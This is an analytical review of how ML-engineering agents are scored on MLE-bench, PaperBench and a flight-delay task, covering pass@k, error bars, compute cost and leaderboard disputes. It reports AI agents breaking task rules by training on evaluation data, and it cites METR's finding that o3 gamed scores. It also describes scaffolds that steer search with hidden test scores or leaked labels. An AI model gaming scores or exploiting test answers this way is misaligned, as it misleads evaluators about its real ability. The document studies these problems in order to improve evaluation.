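The gain from three attempts is clearly real on this task, with a 95% interval of 0.0063 to 0.0098, but three attempts are far too few to tell which agent is better. Going from three to ten attempts adds only 0.0055. Most of the benefit comes from making unluckily low scores less likely. Between one attempt and ten, the 5th percentile rises by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

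These gains are about what we would expect from the spread between attempts. Within a typical pairing, scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107. If they followed a bell curve, the median best-of-3 would be 0.82 standard deviations, or about 0.0088, above the median single attempt, and the median best-of-10 would be about 0.0160 above it. The measured gains are slightly smaller, perhaps partly because Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka drew attempts with replacement, so a set of ten contained only about nine different attempts on average.

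An oracle that picked the best attempt by its holdout score gave the same medians as this method, and the average difference was at most 0.00005 AUC. A user with a good evaluation set would therefore have chosen attempts almost as good without seeing the holdout scores.

The main reason is the amount of data. With a million flights, the sampling error in a holdout score is about 0.0005, roughly a twentieth of the spread between attempts, so the oracle gains very little from luck. The evaluation set is ten times smaller, so its error should be about 0.0015, still far below the spread. Both sets therefore put the attempts of a pairing in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. On a test set of only 1,000 flights, the error would be about 0.015, more than the spread, and the oracle would often pick an attempt that scored best by luck. Many MLE-bench test sets are a tenth of the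 competition's original training data, so some may be small enough for this to matter.

The conditions were also favourable in other ways. All attempts used the same evaluation set, whereas AIDE's programs can each compute their scores differently, and the user chose between at most ten attempts, not hundreds of programs. The evaluation flights also came from the same year as the holdout. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on a million flights from 2007, the gain from best-of-3 fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022. The rank correlation between a program's 2006 and 2007 scores was only 0.38 within a pairing. A validation score can identify the best attempt only if the validation data resemble the data the program will be used on.

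### Rule-breaking attempts and the maximum

The agents could change the program however they liked, as long as it trained only on the training file and did not use the flights it was scoring to compute features (the inputs to the model). Ten of the 312 attempts broke one of these rules. Five added the evaluation file to their training data and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293 on the holdout. The other five computed features from the batch of flights they were scoring, and scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036. The seven highest scores overall came from these ten attempts. The best attempt that followed the rules scored 0.7695.

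No agent saw the holdout, so these scores are valid measurements of the programs. The five that trained on the evaluation file broke the task's rules. They had twice as much training data as allowed, half of it from the same year as the holdout, and the extra data may have made them better.

Rule-breaking can also distort an average, but much less. Five of the 52 attempts by the pairing of Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash broke the rules. Counting them raises the pairing's average from 0.7379 to 0.7427, enough to move it from fifth to third of the six pairings. Counting rule-breaking attempts raises the experiment's top score by more than ten times as much, from 0.7695 to 0.8293.

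A maximum is vulnerable because a single rule-breaking attempt can set it, and more attempts make such an attempt more likely. If a user draws attempts at random from all 312 and keeps the highest score without checking the rules, the chance of picking one of the top seven is about 2% with one attempt, 7% with three and 20% with ten. The median best-of-3 score barely changes with rule checks (0.7499 without them and 0.7493 with them), because most sets of three contain no rule-breaking attempt.

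Validation selection doesn't protect against a program that has trained on the evaluation file, because the program has already seen the answers and will probably score even better on that file than on the holdout. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka considered automatically flagging any attempt whose best evaluation score was more than 0.03 above its holdout score, but this would have thrown out two legitimate attempts and missed two that trained on the evaluation file. They instead traced how each program used the data and read every suspicious case. They recommend preventing violations where possible, for example by letting the agent request a score on the evaluation data without giving it the labels.

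Chan and colleagues ran their plagiarism detector on every MLE-bench submission that won a medal and read the logs that another tool had flagged. They found no plagiarism or rule-breaking. Medal-winning attempts are the right ones to check first for pass@k, because other attempts cannot raise the score.

Evaluators have found more score gaming in newer models. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks gamed the score, raising it without doing the work the task called for. According to METR, counting those attempts would have put o3 well beyond the human experts. At that rate, about a third of sets of ten attempts would contain at least one gamed result. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that METR staff read unusually high-scoring attempts by hand and leave successful cheating out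 of the published results, though they may miss some.

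## Test scores used during runs on the MLE-bench leaderboard

Toledo and colleagues gave their agents access to hidden test scores in an experiment to measure how much score agents lose through imperfect selection. Some teams have also used test scores during the runs they entered on MLE-bench's public leaderboard, which reports the results as plain averages over three attempts. If a scaffold scores every program against the test answers and acts on the result, each attempt ends with the best of many programs, picked by test score, and averaging three attempts does not remove that selection.

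Entrants can use test scores during runs because they grade their own submissions. OpenAI's MLE-bench repository includes the scripts that prepare each test set and the code that grades submissions, so anyone who runs the benchmark has the answers.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell what an agent saw, as a dispute over the agent Cobra shows. Its developers asked for a place on the leaderboard in BenMyoung's *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* (2026). A commenter, snl3576, noticed that Cobra checked its files with the command "grade-sample", which prints the score, the medal cut-offs and any medal won, instead of the official validity check. BenMyoung replied that Cobra's code discards this output, so the agent learns only whether its file is valid, sometimes more than 20 times in an attempt. The developers have not published the part of the code that would confirm this. They also logged the output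 and used it for debugging early on, so they could see test scores even if Cobra could not.

### Stopping at the first medal

An agent can benefit from the test set without seeing a score. *KAPSO* (Nadafian, Mohammadshahi and Yazdani, 2026) describes an agent listed on the leaderboard as Leeroo, the team's name. Each attempt ends when it has used 24 hours or $200, or as soon as MLE-bench's grader awards the current submission any medal. *KAPSO* reports a medal rate of 50.67% ± 1.33 and compares it with the rates of agents such as AIDE, which choose their final program by validation score.

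Suppose an agent can write 12 programs in 24 hours, and each has an independent 10% chance of a medal. If the agent submits one at random, its medal rate is 10%. If the scaffold grades each program on the test set and stops at the first medal, the attempt fails only when all 12 programs fail, which has a probability of 0.9^12, or 28%. The medal rate rises to 72%, although the programs are no better. Three such attempts would also average about 72%, and a leaderboard would show that as an ordinary mean score. But it is a pass@12 score, where k counts programs rather than attempts. The agent would also look faster, because it would write about seven programs per attempt on average.

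Stopping after the agent earns a medal also keeps it from losing that medal. In the 100-hour experiment by Chan and colleagues, GPT-4o sometimes lost medals by continuing to work.

The gain in practice is smaller than in this example, because programs from one attempt resemble each other and validation scores are a better guide than chance. For some agents it may be close to zero. *ScienceFlow* plots the share of the 22 low-complexity competitions in which its agent had reached a medal at any point so far. After 24 hours the share was 80.3%, exactly the medal rate of the programs the agent finally submitted. If the plot counts medals as described, the agent lost none through its choice of which programs to submit. But selection by test score helped the Meta agents a good deal, so an agent with weaker validation could gain a lot.

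### From 17% to 78%

OpenAI asks entrants to repeat the evaluation at least three times and report the average medal rate, counting any missing result as a failure. It also suggests a standard time limit and machine, but entrants may use different ones if they say so. The table lists every entry that set a new record except R&D-Agent, which led for one day in May 2025 with 22.4%.

| Date of entry | Agent | Language model | Medal rate |
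|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 31.6% |
| July 2025 | Neo | Undisclosed | 34.2% |
| September 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek R1 | 36.4% |
| October 2025 | Operand ensemble | GPT-5 | 39.6% |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent (FM-Agent) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% |
| November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 48.4% |
| December 2025 | Leeroo (KAPSO) | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 50.7% |
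| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 56.4% |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | Disarray | Four models from three companies | 77.8% |

Better language models explain part of the rise. R&D-Agent scored 22.4% with o1-preview and, four months later, 35.1% with GPT-5 in runs half as long. The entries also used different hardware, so the table does not isolate the effect of any one change.

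Disarray's lead of more than 16 points equals about 12 competitions. The lead was largest on the high-complexity competitions, where Disarray won medals in 71.1% of attempts and PiEvolve in 40.0%. Disarray's developers did not publish the agent's source code.

In February 2026 OpenAI's leaderboard gained a "Known Leakage" column, with ticks for Disarray and another agent, LoongFlow. A tick means that the entrants reported that their agent used leaked test labels, and OpenAI applies it only to entries submitted after 24 April 2025. A dash therefore means only that the entrants did not report using leaked labels, not that anyone checked.

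*Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026) reported a score of 62.66%. A commenter, AtrixTang, read LoongFlow's published code and found that it graded every new submission file against the test answers. LoongFlow then used these grades to decide which programs to develop further. AtrixTang objected that the longer such an agent runs, the more it learns about the answers, and that the result measures "search efficiency over a leaked answer key".

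In the Meta experiments, using test scores throughout the search raised the medal rate of a similar evolutionary agent by 12.4 points. Subtracting the same amount from LoongFlow's score would leave about 50%, but this is only a rough guide because the two agents used different language models and search methods.

### Competitions with leaked answers

An agent can also find answers in the files it receives, without access to the grader. OpenAI lists known faults in 11 of the 75 competitions, and in four of them the data reveal the answers. In a competition on recognising gestures, the public test files contain the test labels. In one on locating smartphones by satellite, log files make it easy to get a perfect score, and in one on segmenting kidney images, extra files allow a nearly perfect score. The fourth competition asks whether a request for a free pizza succeeded, and one field names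 the person who gave the pizza. OpenAI recommends dropping that competition.

These four competitions are worth at most 5.3 points of the overall medal rate, so leaked labels cannot explain most of Disarray's lead. Even if Disarray won medals in all four only because of the leaks, it would have scored 72.4% without them, well ahead of every other entry at the time.

Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*, an article favourable to Disarray's rival Baidu, reports that Disarray got "0.0 error" in the satellite positioning competition. It attributes this score to pass-or-fail feedback from the private test set and the use of outside data. The log files that OpenAI lists are a simpler explanation, though they do not rule out feedback from the test set.

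The remaining faults include missing data and a speech competition in which the same speakers appear in the training and test sets. In three other competitions, the best human score is barely above the median. A tiny improvement can move an entry past a large share of the teams, so a medal is weak evidence of skill. These three are low-complexity competitions, as are the pizza competition and one with missing columns, so five of the 22 tasks in MLE-bench Lite have known faults, and each task is worth 4.5 points.

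OpenAI put off fixing these faults because fixing them would make new scores incomparable with old ones. It told entrants to keep counting the faulty competitions and planned a second version of MLE-bench, with a column to show which version each score came from. Papers from August and September 2026 still used the original 75 competitions or the 22 easier ones, which suggests that the second version had not replaced the first by then.

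### Issue 138

In March 2026 (on the 23rd, according to Machine Heart), the maintainers moved Disarray and LoongFlow to a separate table. Within days, someone filed a public complaint on the MLE-bench repository (issue 138), arguing that at least two agents still in the main table also used test results.

One was FM-Agent, Baidu's system, which is called Famou-Agent on the leaderboard. According to the author of the issue, its published code graded each program on the private test set and used this quantity to guide the search:

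fitness = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) + b

Here s is the test score, with its sign reversed if lower scores are better, and b is 0 for no medal, 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. The first term is always between 0 and 1, so a program with a medal always ranks above one without. Raising an accuracy from 0.90 to 0.91 adds only about 0.002 to the fitness, plus 1 if the new score crosses the bronze cut-off. The search would therefore favour programs that win medals, which are what the leaderboard counts.

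When submitting its results, the FM-Agent team said that its feedback came "solely from an independently partitioned validation set". The person who opened the issue replied that no published version of the code could score programs on validation data. They also said that the team emptied the repository on 15 March 2026, after people had begun asking about test feedback, although older copies survived. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary search guided by an evaluator's scores and reports 43.56% as an average of three attempts, but it does not specify which data the evaluator used on MLE-bench.

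The code is strong evidence that the team once built a search around test scores, but weaker evidence that it did so for its leaderboard entries. The file was in a folder of examples and appears to cover only one competition, on detecting insults. BenMyoung noted that the linked code was for the first version of the agent, not Famou-Agent 2.0. The team could answer the charge by publishing the evaluator and logs for each entry.

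Nobody disputes the facts about the other agent, KAPSO. The issue's author found that its code fully grades every valid submission and ends the attempt after a medal, as Nadafian and colleagues wrote in their paper. KAPSO had nevertheless stayed in the main table.

The person who opened issue 138 did not declare a connection to any entrant. Their proposed remedy, a single table, would have put Disarray back in first place, a position it has advertised on its website. But the claims about FM-Agent and KAPSO concern published code, so anyone with a copy can check them, whatever the motive for opening the issue.

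### Separate tables or disclosure columns

AtrixTang proposed a separate "Oracle / Skyline" table in the LoongFlow discussion before the maintainers split the leaderboard. The argument for a separate table is that an agent guided by test scores is doing a different task, which no Kaggle entrant or working engineer could do. A label beside the score would still leave that agent ranked against agents that had to choose without test scores.

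Another commenter, JunnHuo, preferred labels showing whether a team had published its code and whether the agent had avoided test feedback. JunnHuo argued that many entries give too little detail for anyone to tell whether they belong in a separate table. A maintainer, joe-needham, replied that source code and full methods were not required, but that the leaderboard already had a column for available source code. He accepted LoongFlow's entry on 20 February 2026.

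Issue 138 argues at more length for columns, proposing one table that also shows hardware, outside knowledge and test feedback, because the entries in the main table already differed in all three. Of the 28 entries in that table, 15 had complete published code, eight had partial code and five had none. Moving only the teams that disclosed test feedback out of the table would reward teams that used it without disclosing it.

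That is a good argument against relying on admissions, but disclosure columns rely on them too. The author also argued that nobody had shown test feedback to matter more than a large hardware advantage, though the Meta experiments show that test feedback matters a great deal. A separate table is therefore safer for a known case such as LoongFlow, because many readers look only at the ranking. For entries that nobody can check, a column marked "unverified" would be more accurate than a place in either table.

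### After the pause

OpenAI paused new submissions on 24 April 2026, and BenMyoung wrote the next day that the Cobra team would wait for the new criteria. A request from May, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026), gives an idea of what entrants now have to promise. It states that the scaffold of an agent called Orze does not show the agent any signals from the hidden test set. This promise would exclude LoongFlow's method. Read literally, it might allow stopping at the first medal, because the scaffold can read the grade and end the attempt without telling the agent anything.

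Orze won medals in 20 of 22 competitions with one attempt at each, but its developers had changed the list of competitions from OpenAI's Lite set. They left out one on taxi fares, in which Orze had won no medal, saying that the grader was at fault. In its place they included Spaceship Titanic, in which Orze won gold. On OpenAI's list, the result would be 19 out of 22, or 86.4%.

Later papers chose which earlier scores to compare against. In August 2026 *ScienceFlow* reported 70.22% on all 75 competitions, 4.92 points above the best earlier score in its table, which omits Disarray. The ScienceFlow agent never saw test labels or feedback based on them, so a score well above 60% does not by itself suggest that an agent used the test set.

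The same month, *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reported 60 medals out of 75, or 80.0%. The system runs groups of agents, has an external evaluator score each result, and uses those scores to plan the next round. This figure counts medals from one final result per competition, while ScienceFlow's is an average over three attempts. A fair comparison would also depend on which data the evaluator used during the search.

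*Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) openly reports a best-of-many result. Its score on MLE-bench Lite is the share of the 22 competitions in which the strongest recorded result earned a medal, and the paper warns that this is not a pass@1 estimate. Each competition also has three "confirmations", but some of these only regrade the same prediction file. Regrading confirms the file's score but doesn't measure how often a new attempt would do as well.

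## What the error bars measure

Most published averages are followed by a ± figure, such as 16.9 ± 1.1 for o1-preview on MLE-bench. This is usually the standard error of the mean (SEM), an estimate of how far the average would typically move if researchers repeated the experiment. Its size depends on what they repeat. Running the same agent again on the same tasks gives the seed error, which comes only from randomness in the agent's runs. Choosing a new set of similar tasks gives the task error, which is often much larger. On PaperBench, the language model that grades the work can also give the same submission different scores. Few papers specify which of these sources their ± covers.

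### Two error bars for one agent

Chan and colleagues describe the ± in their main table as one standard error of the mean. They appear to have calculated it as √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the medal rate and N is the number of seeds times 75 competitions, since this formula fits the figures in the table below.

| Agent | Medal rate | N | Formula | Published ± |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 16.9% | 1,200 | 1.08 | 1.1 |
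| GPT-4o, AIDE | 8.7% | 2,700 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 7.6% | 225 | 1.77 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 4.4% | 225 | 1.37 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1, AIDE | 3.0% | 225 | 1.14 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, MLAgentBench scaffold | 0.8% | 225 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

The last two rows fit the formula if these agents had four and five seeds instead of the stated three. The public leaderboard also supports this. It lists Llama 3.1 at 10.23% on the 22 low-complexity competitions, which is nine medals in 88 attempts, or four for each competition. No number of medals in 66 attempts gives that percentage. One result elsewhere in the paper does not fit the formula. GPT-4o without a graphics processor scored 9.1 ± 1.0 over three seeds, but the formula gives ± 1.9.

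The leaderboard uses a different method. OpenAI asks entrants to calculate the medal rate for each seed, then divide the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of seeds. The leaderboard lists o1-preview in AIDE at 17.12 ± 0.61. Sixteen seeds cannot produce that score, since 205 medals would give 17.08% and 206 would give 17.17%. The smallest number of seeds that fits is 19, with 244 medals. Going from 16 to 19 seeds would lower the formula's 1.1 only to 1.0, so most of the drop to 0.61 comes from the change of method.

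The effect is larger for agents with three seeds. An older copy of Chan and colleagues' leaderboard listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 19.4 ± 4.9 on the low-complexity competitions. The current leaderboard lists it at 19.70 ± 1.52.

### Seed error and task error

Suppose an agent always wins a medal in 10 of 75 competitions, wins one half the time in 5 and never wins one in the other 60. Its true medal rate is 16.7%, close to o1-preview's. Only the results of those five competitions vary between seeds, so the medal count has a standard deviation of √(5 × 0.25), or 1.12, which is 1.5 percentage points. Over three seeds, the SEM is 1.5/√3, or about 0.9 points.

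If the 75 competitions were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, another sample might include seven certain wins, or 13. The agent's chance of a medal varies between competitions with a standard deviation of 0.35, and dividing that by √75 gives an error of 4.0 points, which more seeds do not reduce.

| Seeds | Seed error | √(p(1 − p)/N) | Seed and task error together |
|---|---|---|---|
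| 3 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 36 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.0 |

The formula in the middle column measures neither error correctly. It counts 16 attempts at one competition as attempts at 16 different competitions, so its result shrinks as seeds are added even though the benchmark still has only 75 competitions. The result is also larger than the seed error because it includes differences in difficulty between competitions.

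If we again assume that o1-preview had about a 49% chance of a medal in 26 competitions and no chance in the rest, its task error is roughly 2.7 points, compared with published figures of 1.1 and 0.61.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls seed error "prediction noise" and task error "data noise", and criticises evaluations that report only the variation between runs. Seed error is enough if only the benchmark's own questions matter, as in a driving test with a published list of questions. But most people read a benchmark score as a sign of wider ability, and then task error matters too. For MLE-bench, the 4.0 points in the example is only a rough guide to the size of the error, because Chan and colleagues selected the 75 competitions by hand from 586 candidates.

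Task error matters less when two agents attempt the same tasks, since a hard set of competitions lowers both scores. Suppose a second agent matches the one in the example, except that it always wins five competitions the first never wins. It then scores 6.7 points higher. With three seeds each, the standard error of that gap would be about 6.3 points if the agents had attempted separate sets of competitions, but it falls to 3.1 when they are compared competition by competition. The gap is about one standard error in the first case and just over two in the second. Wang gives a similar example for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. Two models that score about 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level if their scores are treated as independent, but by only two to four points if the comparison is paired and averages over repeated answers.

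Wang also found that on many benchmarks, with one attempt per task, the standard error of the gap between two models is about √(p(1 − p)/N), where N is now the number of tasks. If this holds for MLE-bench, the standard error at a medal rate of 76% is 4.9 points. Pro² Agent's lead of 5.3 points, from a single attempt at each competition, would then be about one standard error.

### Why some entries show ± 0.00

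Disarray's score on the low-complexity competitions is 90.91 ± 0.00 because it won medals in 20 of the 22 competitions in each of three seeds. It may not have won medals in the same 20 each time, and a fourth seed could well give a different total. If an agent were certain of 18 medals and had an even chance of a medal in each of the other four competitions, its true SEM over three seeds would be 2.6 points, but about 8% of the time all three seeds would give the same total and an error bar of zero.

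An SEM from three seeds is a rough estimate. Medals come in whole numbers, so the smallest non-zero SEM on 75 competitions is 0.44, which occurs when two seeds tie and the third differs by one medal. Four leaderboard entries have this SEM, including Disarray's overall score of 77.78 ± 0.44. With three seeds, a 95% interval requires multiplying the SEM by 4.3 rather than the usual 2.

Five entries have incomplete seeds, with missing competitions counted as failures. This padding never raises a score, but it can widen or narrow the error bar for reasons unrelated to the agent's skill. An agent that won 45 medals in each of three seeds would score 60.0 ± 0.0. If the third seed had crashed before finishing four of the competitions it would have won, the result would be 58.2 ± 1.8. A competition missing from every seed counts as a failure each time, so it lowers the score without changing the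 error bar.

### PaperBench and its judge

Starace and colleagues report the standard error of the mean (SEM) over three runs for each model, including 21.0 ± 0.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13.2 ± 0.3 for o1. They also publish the score of every attempt at every paper. The three columns of o1 attempts average 15.0%, 11.5% and 13.3%, which gives an SEM of 1.0 rather than the reported 0.3.

The grouping into columns is arbitrary, because the first attempt at one paper has no connection with the first attempt at another, and the 0.3 may have come from a different grouping. Combining the spread of the three attempts at each paper avoids this problem and gives 0.9. An SEM calculated from three groups is a third of its true value or less about one time in ten. For Claude, combining the spreads gives 0.85, close to the published 0.8. However, Claude's individual scores average 19.8% instead of 21.0%,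 a bigger difference than one would expect from the ±.

The standard errors for single papers are also too small, by about 18% with three attempts, because their formula divides by the number of attempts rather than by one fewer, as is usual for small samples.

Claude's scores range from 5% on one paper to 41% on another, so the choice of papers matters more than the agent's luck. The spread between papers implies a standard error of about 2.0 points. That figure already reflects the thousands of separate requirements in the rubrics, and requirements for one paper tend to succeed or fail together. Starace and colleagues nonetheless argue that the number of papers can be misleading because there are so many requirements. The papers also aren't a random sample, because Starace and colleagues approached 42 authors and included the 20 papers whose authors agreed to help.

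Random variation in the judge's marking is already part of the variation between attempts, since the judge marks each attempt separately. If the judge is consistently too generous or too strict, it shifts every attempt's score in the same direction, and the SEM doesn't capture the error. To test for this, Starace and colleagues compared the judge with human marking on replications of five papers. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrongly passed and wrongly failed requirements. The judge scored 0.94 on whether results matched the paper, 0.82 on whether code ran and 0.72 on whether code looked correct. It was therefore least accurate in the category where agents earn nearly all their points (Claude met 35.4% of the requirements for correct code, by weight, and under 2% of the others).

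### AIDE's own comparisons

Jiang and colleagues compared o1-preview alone with o1-preview in AIDE on the 22 low-complexity MLE-bench competitions. The medal rate rose from 7.6% ± 2.6 to 36.4% ± 7.9 (p < 0.01, t-test). They do not give the number of seeds, but the figures are consistent with three. Five medals in 66 attempts is 7.6%, and seeds with one, two and two medals have a standard deviation of 2.6 points. No split of five medals across three seeds gives a standard error of the mean of 2.6. The ± therefore seems to be the standard deviation between seeds, and the standard errors would be about 1.5 and 4.5 points.

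On that reading, a standard t-test on the three seeds gives p ≈ 0.004 for medals, which agrees with the paper. For gold medals alone, where the rate rose from 6.1% to 21.2%, it gives about 0.02, although Jiang and colleagues report p < 0.01 for every measure. Both tests account only for seed error. But a 29-point gap on the same 22 competitions is hard to explain by the choice of competitions, so AIDE's advantage over the bare model is probably real.

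Jiang and colleagues' comparison on 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data has no error bars. AIDE beat 51.38% of human entrants on average, but its results ranged from 13% to 92% across competitions. That spread implies a standard error of 4.9 points and a 95% interval from about 41% to 62%. A person using ChatGPT scored 41.17%. The paper gives only an average for that baseline, so a paired comparison is impossible, and AIDE's ten-point lead could plausibly be luck. Its 16-point lead over H2O, a conventional automated machine learning tool, is more convincing.

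### Intervals for best-of-k

The 34.1% that o1-preview reached with eight attempts has no ± in the text, and the ±1.1 for its single-attempt score does not apply to it. A best-of-k score depends mostly on competitions where the agent succeeds occasionally, so a few lucky attempts can change it a lot. If the 75 competitions count as a sample, the standard error of the 34.1% could be as high as 5.5 points, the value it would take if every competition had an estimate of either 0% or 100%.

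Researchers can estimate the seed error by bootstrapping. For each competition, they draw n attempts with replacement from the n they ran and recompute pass@k, then average over the competitions. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To include task error, they would also resample the competitions.

This works badly when k is close to n. For example, *SWE-agent* (2024), a paper on a software engineering agent, reports six runs on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The average success rate was 17.94%, and pass@6, estimated from the same six runs, was 32.67%, or 98 tasks. The rise from pass@5 to pass@6 implies that the agent solved 24 of those 98 tasks in only one run.

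In a resample, each of those 24 tasks has a one-in-three chance of losing its only success, while a task with no successes can never gain one. Resampled scores therefore average about 29.5%, with an interval from roughly 28% to 31%, which excludes the 32.67% score it is meant to describe. The bias is smaller when k is much smaller than n, but resampling still lowers the result.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had 52 attempts per pairing of agent and model, and used k of at most ten. Their resampled intervals for the median gain over one attempt are 0.0085 to 0.0131 for best-of-5 and 0.0113 to 0.0154 for best-of-10. Both intervals reflect random variation between attempts on one flight-delay task and leave out variation between tasks.

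### How many attempts it takes to rank two agents

The same study measured how often a small experiment makes the weaker agent look better. For pairs of agents on the same model, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared the averages of every possible set of three rule-abiding attempts from each agent. The weaker agent had the better average in 28% to 44% of comparisons, depending on the pair, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

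The spread between attempts explains these rates. The standard deviation within a pairing was about 0.0107, so the difference between two three-attempt averages has a standard error of about 0.0087. The largest true gap between two agents on one model was 0.0053, well below that standard error.

To find the number of attempts needed, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used a standard approximation:

attempts per agent = 16 × (standard deviation / gap)²

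Detecting the gap between the best and worst agents with 80% probability at the 5% significance level took 39 attempts per agent on one model, 66 on another and 113 on a third. Halving the gap quadruples the number of attempts needed. These gaps were chosen after the results were known, which tends to make them look larger than they are, so the true requirements may be higher.

A single run can also miss a real difference. Replacing the small GLM-5.3 Flash model with the larger GLM-5.3 improved the average by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors, with about 50 attempts per agent on each model. With only one run of each, the smaller model would still have scored higher 28% of the time.

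Benchmarks with many tasks need fewer seeds, because luck partly cancels out across tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from GitHub. The study tested three models with two scaffolds at two temperature settings (which control how randomly a model picks its words) and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help, because small differences in how servers process requests were enough to make runs diverge.

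Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a two- or three-point gain reported from single runs may be noise. By their calculation, which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka summarise, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. Bjarnason and colleagues also recommend reporting pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, alongside pass@k. For one agent, the average success rate was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%.

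MLE-bench has fewer tasks, so its scores vary more between seeds. The leaderboard's ± 0.61 for o1-preview implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 points between seeds. By the same approximation, detecting a two-point gain would take about 28 seeds, and three seeds can detect only gaps of about six points or more. PiEvolve took the record in January 2026 with 61.33 ± 0.77, beating the previous best, Famou-Agent 2.0, at 59.56 ± 0.89. The gap is 1.8 points with a standard error of 1.2, not counting task error.

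## Matching time, hardware and cost

Smaller error bars and larger values of k both require more attempts, and attempts at these benchmarks are expensive. A user has to run the agent k times to get the published best-of-k score, so that score should be compared with other results that cost as much as k attempts.

### What best-of-k costs on MLE-bench

A standard attempt at one MLE-bench competition runs for up to 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor (GPU), so one attempt at all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours. Best-of-8 takes up to 192 GPU-hours per competition and 14,400 for the full set. The table lists the figures that Chan and colleagues published and the GPU time each one implies.

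| Agent, in AIDE | GPU-hours per competition | GPU-hours for all 75 | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt of 24 hours | 24 | 1,800 | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, one attempt of 100 hours | 100 | 7,500 | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o, best of six attempts of 24 hours | 144 | 10,800 | 17.0% |
| o1-preview, one attempt of 24 hours | 24 | 1,800 | 16.9% |
| o1-preview, best of eight attempts of 24 hours | 192 | 14,400 | 34.1% |

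o1-preview doubled its medal rate with eight times the machine time. Model fees also grow with k. One seed of o1-preview in AIDE read 127.5 million tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) and wrote 15.0 million, on average. Eight seeds would read about a billion and write 120 million.

Chan and colleagues show pass@k only up to half the number of attempts they ran, so a figure for k = 8 took 16 seeds, or 28,800 GPU-hours, more than a user would need to make eight attempts. Their 36 seeds of GPT-4o took 64,800 GPU-hours, or more than seven years on a single GPU. The 22 low-complexity competitions take only 528 GPU-hours per seed, which helps explain why studies with many repeats use them.

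All these totals are upper limits, because an attempt stops early if AIDE reaches 500 programs, and some attempts end when a program overloads the machine's memory or disk. Chan and colleagues found that agents rarely considered how long their code would take. The researchers let a single AIDE program train for up to nine hours, so two slow programs could use three quarters of an attempt.

### One long attempt or several short ones

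Someone with 100 hours of machine time could use it all on one attempt or split it among four. The published GPT-4o results seem to favour splitting it, since six attempts totalling 144 hours earned medals in 17.0% of competitions, compared with 11.8% for one 100-hour attempt.

Six 24-hour attempts take 144 hours, 44 more than the single 100-hour attempt. Four take 96 hours, which is a closer match. GPT-4o's published scores, 8.7% at k = 1 and 17.0% at k = 6, limit its pass@4 to between 13.7% and 17.0%. The lower limit is the value at k = 4 on a straight line between the two scores, and pass@4 can't be below it because each extra attempt adds less to pass@k than the one before. Even at that limit, four attempts score higher than the 100-hour attempt.

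Selection is a bigger problem for the comparison. Pass@k uses oracle selection, while AIDE chose the 100-hour attempt's final program by its own validation scores. A user could get 11.8% from the long attempt without seeing the test answers. They would get between 8.7% and 17.0% from six short attempts, depending on whether they chose one at random or always chose the best. To match the long attempt, their selection method would have to achieve 37% of that possible gain. The requirement would be between 37% and 62% with only four attempts, depending on where pass@4 falls. Discarding invalid files would achieve some of the gain, but Chan and colleagues did not test any way of choosing between finished attempts.

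In the 100-hour experiment, Chan and colleagues raised the limit on programs from 500 to 5,000 as well as the time limit. They give no error bar for the 11.8% result, which does not fit their usual three complete seeds, since 26 medals in 225 attempts would be 11.6% and 27 would be 12.0%.

Whether one long attempt or several shorter ones work better depends on how much the agent improves in its later hours. GPT-4o won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and then added more slowly. The later gains were even smaller in PaperBench, where Starace and colleagues ran o1 for 36 hours in a scaffold that did not let it stop early. Its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and tripling the limit from 12 to 36 hours raised its average replication score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. For an agent like this, a fresh start is likely to be a better use of the time than a longer attempt.

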